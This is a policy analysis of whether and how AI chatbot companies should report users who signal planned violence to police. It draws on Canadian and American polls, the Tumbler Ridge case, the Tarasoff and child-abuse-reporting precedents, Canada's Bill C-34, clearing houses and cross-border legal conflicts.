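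Making the recipient a government agency instead of a hospital lowered the rating by 0.2 points, and changing the purpose from improving the AI to "fighting terrorism" lowered it by 1.4. Neither change was statistically significant. Procedure affected the ratings more, although those effects were also small. Sharing the chats without telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking for consent first, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.

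A good cause did not make people more willing to have their own chats shared. But none of the scenarios said that the user had threatened anyone, and most participants probably imagined an agency reading their questions about work or health. They might judge a stranger's plan to attack a school very differently.

The best evidence of public opinion on a legal duty to report comes from Canada, in Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026). The institute surveyed 4,005 adults between 11 and 17 March 2026, about a month after the Tumbler Ridge killings. It asked whether companies like OpenAI should be "legally required to report" a chatbot user's discussion of "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics" to Canadian authorities. Thirty-two per cent said yes even if the activity was only potentially illegal, and another 45 per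 cent said yes if it was illegal. Nine per cent said no, and 15 per cent were unsure.

Together, 77 per cent supported some kind of duty, but only the 32 per cent clearly wanted a report in a case like the one OpenAI faced in June 2025. Its staff were reading messages that worried some of them but may not have broken any law. Writing about a planned attack in a private chat is often not a crime in itself, so the option that 45 per cent chose would, taken literally, require few reports. Many who chose it may have meant that companies should report serious cases and leave out doubtful ones, which is roughly what OpenAI thought it was doing.

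Age made a large difference:

| Group | Yes, even if potentially illegal | Yes, if illegal | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–34 | 17% | 47% | 14% | 21% |
| Men 35–54 | 21% | 46% | 19% | 14% |
| Men 55 and over | 43% | 40% | 7% | 10% |
| Women 18–34 | 25% | 51% | 5% | 19% |
| Women 35–54 | 29% | 47% | 6% | 18% |
| Women 55 and over | 46% | 41% | 2% | 11% |

Men over 55 were two and a half times as likely as men under 35 to want AI companies to report potentially illegal activity. Younger people probably use chatbots more, so the strictest duty is probably most popular among the people whose conversations it would affect least.

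*The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report* (El Shennawy, 2026) covers an April survey of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Again, 77 per cent supported a duty to report, with 10 per cent opposed and 13 per cent unsure. These readers are not a representative sample. The question asked about "suspected violence", but the article describes the answers as support for reporting suspected *imminent* violence. The difference matters because OpenAI's decision not to call the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar depended on whether violence was imminent.

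The type of harm also affects how much people agree. When the same subscribers chose what a new law on online harms should cover, 92 per cent picked the sexual victimisation of children and 72 per cent picked a duty for chatbot companies to report threats. Almost none of them greatly trusted technology companies with their personal information, yet many supported a duty that relies on those companies to report threats.

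Other polls also show both demand for action and doubt. Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues surveyed 1,454 people for *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) and found that 79 per cent worried about chatbots violating their privacy. But 56 per cent held AI companies mainly responsible when chatbots harm young people, while 12 per cent blamed parents. According to the Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians Call for Heavy AI Regulation* (2026), 68 per cent want the government to regulate AI heavily even if that slows its development, but about three-quarters doubt that any government can keep up.

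The Tumbler Ridge shooting probably raised support for reporting, but the difference between 51 and 77 per cent doesn't show by how much, because the two figures come from different countries and different questions. No pollster appears to have asked the same question before and after an attack, and no American poll from 2026 appears to have asked directly whether chatbot companies should report violent users to the police. Responses may depend as much on whom people have in mind as on the news. The American surveys were about monitoring people in general or sharing the respondent's own chats, while the Canadians had just heard about a specific killer.

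### Blame for reporting and blame for staying silent

OpenAI has faced criticism from both sides. In August 2025 it disclosed that it might report users who threatened others, and the technology site Futurism treated the notice as an admission that the company had been spying on its customers. On the technology forum Slashdot, one reader of the article argued that typing words into a computer program expresses no intention, and called what OpenAI was policing "a thought crime". Another pointed out that days earlier people had demanded that ChatGPT scan conversations for users at risk of suicide, and now they were surprised that it scanned conversations. Someone replied, correctly, that a crowd contains people with different opinions. A company can therefore expect criticism whatever its rule, even if each critic is consistent.

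Six months later, critics faulted OpenAI for having stayed silent. After meeting the company in February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he was disappointed that it had not presented substantial new safety protocols. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't make changes. Geist (2026) called the company "a perfect target for blame" and warned that making chatbot companies liable for not reporting private conversations creates its own risks. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms complained in *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that public debate had quickly moved from gun control to OpenAI.

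A company is more likely to be blamed for failing to report a user who later commits a massacre than for reporting one who turns out to be harmless, because far more people hear about a massacre than about a mistaken police visit. A company that mainly wants to avoid blame may therefore report people on weaker evidence than it would if it gave full weight to the harm from both mistakes.

The earlier formula for when a referral is worth it, with the four-to-one ratio of good to harm that gave a threshold of 20 per cent, can show how strong this effect might be. Let *m* be the chance that the public blames the company for an attack it could have reported, and *n* the chance that the public blames it for a needless referral. A company that weighs each harm only by the blame it expects will:

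refer when P > n / (4m + n)

If the public learns of every missed attack but only one needless referral in 50, the threshold for reporting falls from 20 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But supporters of a legal duty assume the opposite, that nobody finds out when a company ignores a warning. If the public learns of one missed attack in 50 and one needless referral in ten, the threshold rises to 56 per cent and the company reports too little.

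Both assumptions may have been right at different times. A few years ago, investigators had little reason to ask what a killer had typed to a chatbot. Since the Las Vegas explosion and Tumbler Ridge, they have had good reason to, and what they find often ends up in the press or a lawsuit. Missed warnings are now easier to discover, while needless referrals mostly stay hidden, so the pressure on companies probably favours reporting.

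The record mostly fits this account. OpenAI set up its internal alert channel after Las Vegas and announced looser criteria for reporting users sixteen days after Tumbler Ridge. It wrote to Canadian ministers that it had heard their message "loud and clear", The Logic reports. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, says the company would also review past cases for any it should report under the new rules. But OpenAI did not withdraw its policy of reporting users after the August backlash, and no company announced a stricter threshold after police visited the men in Strasbourg, San Francisco and Namyangju.

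But OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its criteria some months before Tumbler Ridge, so the killings may only have sped up a change already under way. The evidence for the pattern also comes largely from one company. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published too little about their thresholds for outsiders to tell whether those have changed. Anthropic started making referrals although it is not known to have missed an attack, perhaps because it had seen what happened to OpenAI or because users were threatening its staff.

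Therapists are a counterexample, because California's legislature narrowed their duty after the *Tarasoff* ruling instead of extending it. They had professional associations that could explain to legislators how a vague duty harmed them and their patients. People who get a needless police visit because of a chatbot have no such association, and some would rather not tell anyone about it.

### What British Columbia wanted and Ottawa left out

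In Canada, two levels of government disagree. On 23 February 2026, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, backed a consistent national threshold for reports by AI companies, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, writes that he also called it unacceptable for companies to decide on their own whether to report concerns about violence.

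Federal ministers agreed that something had to change but not on what. Solomon said all options were on the table. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the online harms bill, saw a need for legislation but told reporters that its form was "still to be determined", according to the radio station 620 CKRM. Fraser wanted to know which conversations the police were "currently blind to", the news outlet paNOW reported, which suggests he was interested in far more than one missed referral. The Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner wanted a framework quickly, but told The Logic that Canadians should not have to sacrifice civil liberties, particularly free speech, to be safe.

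Outside experts also disagreed. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thought a reporting law would have to be narrow. CIGI's article argued for voluntary standards that the government would develop with companies, police and health professionals. It said a strict duty would turn AI companies into something other than technology providers. An article in The Tyee (2026), a Vancouver news site, proposed sending worrying cases to trained threat assessors at an independent commission, so that neither the company nor an armed police unit would have to make the first judgement. It also argued that the legal ambiguity "rewards doing nothing".

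The day after Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it lacked the duty to report violent content to the police that her province had requested. Miller had told her that the government wanted to set out companies' responsibility to report in guidelines instead, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of an AI safety group, said in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the government worked out the details.

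In September, after Mother Jones published the alleged exchanges between ChatGPT and the attacker, Sharma asked Ottawa for a different measure, a change to the criminal law to ensure accountability for AI companies (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). That could mean punishing a company for failing to report a user, or for what its chatbot told the user. The timing suggests she was thinking at least partly of the chatbot's replies, which a reporting threshold would not address.

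When journalists asked Prime Minister Mark Carney about her request on 29 September, he said his government had been looking at AI safety separately from it, according to Karadeglija. His promise of action in Parliament that autumn therefore did not commit him to changing the Criminal Code. British Columbia cannot change the code alone, because criminal law in Canada is federal.

The two governments also have different interests. British Columbia has to pay for Tumbler Ridge's recovery and is suing OpenAI, so it has good reason to insist that the company should have called the police. Ottawa would have to defend a reporting duty against any Charter challenge, and its federal police would have to handle the reports. This may partly explain why Ottawa prefers guidelines, though ministers may simply think that nobody yet knows enough to write a good duty.

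### Who could write a rule in the United States

American officials who want more reporting mostly lack the power to require it. The 21 prosecutors who wrote to AI companies in December can only make requests. They are pushing for a common practice, but they would accept a referral to either the police or a crisis team, so they have not asked every company to do the same thing.

California and New York limited the safety duties in their chatbot laws to self-harm, so those laws don't address when to call the police. A state that tried to regulate this might be constrained by the Stored Communications Act.

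Congress could remove that obstacle or impose a national duty, but it has done neither. Pell and Salgado want it to confirm instead that disclosure is optional. A member who proposed a duty would also face voters who want companies to stop killers but largely distrust both those companies and the government with their data.

### How rules formed for abuse images and for therapists

A rule on child sexual abuse material was much easier to establish. Congress first required online services to report it in 1998. The images are illegal to possess, so companies did not have to agree on what the uploader might do next. Cheon and colleagues note that the duty applies regardless of imminence, which has been a major difficulty in cases of violence. In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, software that recognises copies of known images even after small changes.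 Companies that use it can check uploads against shared lists, which gives them nearly the same threshold. They cannot check for murder plans this way because each plan is new.

Privacy competition is also weaker for child sexual abuse images, since no large company would advertise itself as a safe place for them, but it has still prevented agreement on whether to search for them. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos on iPhones against a list of known abuse images before they were uploaded to iCloud. Security researchers and privacy groups objected, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. Congress required companies to report these images but let them decide whether to search, so they share a rule only on reporting.

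Therapists came to a shared expectation another way, through a well-known court ruling. *Tarasoff* was binding only in California, but it also influenced therapists elsewhere. For a 1984 study, Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch surveyed therapists in several American cities. They found that most had heard of the case, and that many outside California believed the duty it imposed applied to them. Many also wrongly thought it always required them to warn the victim. Therapists had come to treat the ruling as a shared norm, even though many misunderstood what it required.

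The rule for therapists spread partly because they already agreed that confidentiality was the norm and were arguing only about an exception. They also trained in similar ways, belonged to associations that explained the court case behind the rule, and could lose a licence or a lawsuit if they ignored it. The staff who review flagged conversations at AI companies have no common training or licence, and they rarely discuss cases in public. The companies also don't agree on confidentiality. Some treat chats as material they may search and use, while others promise not to look at them.

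Even so, the agreement among therapists was only partial, since states later adopted different rules. That agreement also took time to form. Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969, and the California Supreme Court issued its final ruling seven years later. The killings at Tumbler Ridge happened only ten months ago.

A ruling against OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could establish a duty for AI companies, as *Tarasoff* did for therapists, because lawyers at every other company would read it. That ruling may never come, because the judge may send the cases to British Columbia or decide them on the claim that ChatGPT was a defective product, or OpenAI may settle. Tarasoff's parents also settled, but only after the court had announced the duty.

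## What a clear rule would have to settle

Whoever writes the first shared rule on conversations that signal violence, whether a court, a parliament or the companies themselves, will have to make about ten choices. Companies already make all of them, mostly in private, and will keep making any that the rule leaves open.

### How much danger is enough

A rule has to specify which harms justify calling the police. The narrow option covers only death or serious physical injury, while broader ones add harm to property or to the company's own interests, or any crime. If the rule leaves this open, a company can use a power meant for cases of planned killing to report someone who boasts about shoplifting.

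The rule also has to distinguish suicide from violence. Canada's pending Bill C-34 does this through the scope of its two main measures. In the text published by the House of Commons of Canada, the guidelines on notifying the police cover only danger to "another individual", while the duty to interrupt a conversation also covers suicide and self-harm.

A rule has to settle separately how soon the violence must be and how specific the threat must be. "I'm going out now to shoot someone" is an imminent threat with no named victim, while a plan to kill a particular colleague next summer is specific but distant. A rule could require both imminence and specificity, require only one, or require neither when the user has made real preparations. Vague wording leaves the choice to the company. Hanson describes state laws that require "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal users but leave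 companies unsure when a user counts as expressing suicidal thoughts.

A broad trigger does less harm when the response it requires is mild. A California bill, the PAUSE Act, would apply to "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. According to a California Assembly analysis, a companion chatbot would respond to the first such statement with a warning and a referral to the 988 crisis line. The same wording would work badly as a test for calling the police, because it could fit many angry messages.

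### Who has to notice, and who decides

A duty can begin when an employee reads a message, when software flags it, or earlier if the law orders companies to search. Lior expects companies under such a duty to make conversations inaccessible unless a classifier flags them. What a company knows would then depend on how it sets the classifier, so two companies under the same law could know very different amounts.

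One compromise is to let companies choose whether to search conversations for threats but set a deadline for reading severe flags. Without a deadline, a company can put off learning about a threat by leaving the flag unopened. OpenAI already tries to review self-harm alerts in under an hour, so a few hours for a severe threat seems realistic.

Most proposals call for a person to decide but don't specify who. This matters when staff disagree, as OpenAI's reportedly did over the Tumbler Ridge attacker. A rule could let one trained reviewer make a report over a manager's objection, or it could require two people to agree, which would produce fewer reports. It could also send threats against the company to an outside reviewer, since Anthropic's staff are unlikely to be neutral about a threat to blow up their office. Lior warns that human oversight has proved fragile over time in other areas of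 technology. A reviewer who dismisses hundreds of flags a week may stop reading them closely.

### What the police get and what the user learns

ABC News reported that the 21 American prosecutors who wrote to AI companies in December would accept a report to either the police or a mental health crisis team. The choice of team matters if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, because its emergency exception would let a company send a user's messages to a county's crisis team but not to a charity's helpline. The company could only encourage the user to call the helpline.

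Cheon and colleagues recommend that a company's report to police contain the relevant excerpts and the necessary identifying details, and that police go through legal process for anything more. Companies that set their own limits may leave out things the police need. Anthropic withheld the user's words in San Francisco, and a defence lawyer in Brazil says OpenAI left out ChatGPT's replies.

A rule should also make the company keep the rest of the conversation, because an innocent user may need it to explain the excerpt. Bill C-34 requires social media companies that take down content for inciting violence to preserve it for a year, and then destroy it unless a court order or other legal demand requires them to keep it. The bill has no matching provision for chatbots.

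American banks may not tell customers about suspicious-activity reports. Cheon and colleagues propose that AI companies tell users about a referral once the danger has passed, unless this would increase the risk, obstruct an investigation or breach legal confidentiality. A company that didn't tell the user would record its reasons. Bill C-34 bars social media companies from mentioning a police report when they notify users about flagged content, but it neither bars nor requires such notice for chatbots.

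An appeal can't undo a police visit, but it could restore the user's account and correct what the police keep on file. Without that correction, a harmless person may have a record that affects how the next officer treats them. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends deadlines for responding to complaints and human review of high-risk ones. It recommends these for complaints about harmful chatbot replies, but they would suit complaints about referrals equally well.

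### Protecting companies and checking their work

A law that protects companies only when they report in good faith encourages them to report doubtful cases. A more balanced safe harbour would also protect a documented decision not to report, as long as the company followed its procedure. The safe harbour should not cover claims about what the chatbot told the user, because a company could then escape liability for a dangerous product by running a good reporting system.

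A company can audit itself, hire an auditor or answer to a regulator. Florida's attorney general wants a harsher option for companies whose chatbots participate in crimes. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, the proposed legislation would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and a *monitorship*, in which an outsider oversees the company.

Finding the mistakes among dismissed flags is harder than it sounds. In the earlier example with 800 million users, reviewers wrongly dismiss 144 people who are planning an attack, among about 792,000 dismissed conversations. If an auditor reads 3,000 of those at random, the expected number of planners in the sample is:

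3,000 × 144 / 792,000 ≈ 0.55

The sample would usually contain none, and the auditor might conclude that the reviewers had missed nobody. The auditor would do better to read the dismissed conversations that the software had rated most severe, and to check whether the company had flagged anyone whom police later arrested for violence.

The most useful figures to publish would be the numbers of flags, reviews, dismissals and referrals, the time from flag to decision, and the share of referrals in which police found a real danger. The police would have to supply the last figure, so a rule that binds only companies would not be enough to obtain it.

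### One conversation under four rules

Suppose a user writes one evening that he has bought a shotgun for an attack. He describes walking into a crowded building and opening fire, but doesn't give a date or name a building or person. The chatbot refuses to help, software flags the conversation, and a reviewer reads it the next morning.

Under a strict imminence rule, like the one OpenAI applied in June 2025, the reviewer finds no sign that the attack is close, so the company bans the account without telling anyone.

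Cheon and colleagues propose a narrow exception for concrete preparations, which requires the reviewer to confirm that the man intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. If the reviewer believes what the man wrote about the gun, the company can send the police his name and the relevant messages.

A legal duty based on knowledge might or might not require the company to act, depending on its wording. It would not if legislators copied California's rule for therapists, because the user has not threatened a reasonably identifiable victim. But if they copied the banks' duty to report a reasonable suspicion, the company would have to report him.

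A supervised escalation policy like the NYU Center on Tech Policy's would let the company choose whether to report him, because the threat is neither specific nor imminent. The company would have to follow its written policy, and an inspector could later ask for its reasons. If the Stored Communications Act applies, the company would also have to believe there is an emergency before reporting him.

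The table changes one detail at a time. The column headed "Duty to report suspicion" assumes the bank-style duty.

| Change to the conversation | Strict imminence | Exception for preparation | Duty to report suspicion | Supervised escalation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No report | Report | Report | Company chooses |
| He says he will do it tomorrow at his former workplace | Report | Report | Report | Report |
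| He does not mention having a gun | No report | No report | Probably a report | Company chooses |
| He says it is a scene for a novel | No report | Report only if the reviewer disbelieves him | Probably a report | Company chooses |
| Nobody reads the flag | No report | No report | No report, if only a person's knowledge counts | No report, but an inspector may find a breach |

The exception for preparation and the duty to report suspicion both cover the original conversation, but only the duty covers the man who doesn't mention a gun. Men like him are probably far more common than men who do, so the duty would produce many more reports, most of them about people who never meant to act.

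The exception also has a weakness, because a reviewer usually can't check whether the man really bought a shotgun. Police would visit someone who lied about buying a gun as a joke and miss someone who had one but didn't mention it.

### What a clearing house could do

A central clearing house could receive reports from every company, set aside the weak ones and send the rest to the right police force. Its staff might also notice that two companies had each reported the same man for something too minor to matter on its own. But its database would hold the names of many people who had done nothing, so the rule would have to specify when staff must delete those names.

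A rule could start with a standard form for reports to police, since American police struggle with reports of child abuse images when basic details are missing. For violence, the form should at least state how urgent the case seems, whether an employee has read the messages, and how the company linked the account to a particular person.

Germany has come closer to a clearing house for threats. A 2021 change to its law on social networks required large platforms to send certain illegal posts, including death threats, to a central office at the Federal Criminal Police Office. The government expected about 250,000 reports a year. Google and Meta sued, and in March 2022 a Cologne court ruled that Germany could not impose this duty on companies based in another EU country. The office still exists and now receives the reports that Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires. But German legislators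 designed it for social media posts, and its officers would find private chats harder to judge.

If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, companies could share account names, but not messages, with a private clearing house for threats in the United States. The Act has an exception for child abuse reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but none for a private body that handles threats. A government office could receive both names and messages in an emergency, but it might need a warrant to open messages that no company employee had read.

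AI companies do not appear to have a joint standard for reporting violent conversations. One possible model is Lantern, which an industry group called the Tech Coalition launched in 2023 to fight child sexual exploitation. A company that finds an abusive account can share details such as an email address, and the other members look for the same person and decide for themselves what to do. A version for violence could make it harder for a banned user to move to a competitor, but it could also spread one company's mistake to all the others.

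OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share a contractor for milder responses, the crisis service ThroughLine. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that ThroughLine is exploring a service to prevent violent extremism and is in talks with the Christchurch Call, an initiative that New Zealand and France launched after the 2019 mosque attacks. If the three companies agreed on when to send users to that service, they would have a common threshold for offering help, though not for calling the police.

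### Who could write the rule

An elected legislature has the best claim to decide how much privacy people should give up for safety, but it works slowly. Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 four months after the Tumbler Ridge killings. Even if the bill became law in the spring of 2027, the first guidance would not come until 2028, because the government expects the new regulator to need 12 to 18 months. The government has a majority, so the minister will decide whether to take opposition amendments seriously, according to MediaPolicy.ca. In the United States, separate state laws could leave companies with dozens of different thresholds.

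Courts can act without a vote, but only after somebody sues. Lior expects judges to work out a duty for AI companies case by case, and counts ten states where therapists' duty comes from court rulings instead of statutes. The judges would mostly hear from the families of people killed by someone a company didn't report. People whom the police visited by mistake would find it harder to sue, because companies that report in good faith are protected, so the rulings would probably favour more reporting. And if a court found that OpenAI was careless about one account, a reviewer at Google still wouldn't know what to do about another.

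A regulator can revise a guideline after seeing how companies apply it, but companies and users may wait a long time to learn what the rule is. The United States has no federal regulator with this job, so Congress would have to create one or give the job to an existing agency.

The companies could act fastest by agreeing on a standard among themselves, but they have the weakest claim to set one because they would be weighing their own legal risk against their users' privacy.

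Antitrust law limits what AI companies could agree on. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that this argument could not justify an agreement to suppress competition. A shared minimum standard for emergency reports would probably survive an antitrust challenge, because companies could still compete on privacy in other ways. An agreement not to offer chat services that the company can't read would be much riskier. The companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object, or ask Congress for an exemption like the one it granted in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats.

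The 21 prosecutors could bring the companies together. They wrote to at least ten companies, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and asked for meetings. But if officials helped write the standard, defendants would have a better argument that companies were searching conversations on the government's behalf.

Companies could agree now on a report form and on how quickly to review severe flags, because neither involves much conflict between safety and privacy. Legislators, or a regulator who answers to them, should set the threshold for calling the police, since that requires weighing safety against privacy.

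### When the user is in another country

Most ChatGPT users live outside the United States, so an American company often has to judge a threat in another language and find a police force it has never dealt with. The same words can also mean different things in different places. Mentioning a newly bought rifle is unremarkable in Texas but would be alarming in Seoul, where the law lets almost nobody keep a gun at home.

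An American company may also face conflicting laws. The Canadian bill would treat all regulated services the same wherever they are based, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Its guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, Canada's federal police, would therefore apply to OpenAI. But if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, OpenAI would have to send the user's messages through an American agency such as the FBI. It could probably give the RCMP the user's name and address directly, because the limits on sharing account records apply only to American governmental bodies. The RCMP would still have to wait for the messages.

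Congress could solve this by adding trusted foreign police forces to the exception. It has already allowed some foreign governments, including the United Kingdom's and Australia's, to demand data directly from American companies under agreements with the United States. Before signing one, the US government must find that the other country adequately protects privacy and civil liberties.

A list of trusted countries would also protect users whose governments treat dissent as violence. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send abroad a summary of government instructions about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo's Hong Kong business gave Chinese investigators information about the account, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo was answering a demand, but a company that volunteers a report could do similar harm by mistake. An Iranian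 who types "death to the dictator" is repeating a common protest chant, which a classifier or a hurried reviewer might take for a death threat.

One safeguard would be to report only plans that would also count as serious violence under the law of the company's home country, as many extradition treaties require an act to be a crime in both countries. The company could also refuse to send names to police who are likely to torture people. Refusing could leave someone in danger without a warning, so the rule should say who may make that decision and require a record of the reasons. Cheon and colleagues also want companies to publish any criteria that differ between countries, so users know which ones apply to them.

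### Conversations the rule cannot reach

Many apps run on a model that another company supplies. The supplier may not keep copies of the conversations, and the app's maker may not have trained reviewers. A rule that covers these conversations has to specify which company must act, or each may assume that the other will.

A rule for AI companies can't cover models that people run on their own computers, because no company receives the conversation. Legislators could require the software to scan chats on the device, but anyone who controls the computer can remove the scanner. They could also restrict the publication of new open-weight models, but that would seriously hurt researchers and small businesses, and people would keep the copies they have already downloaded.
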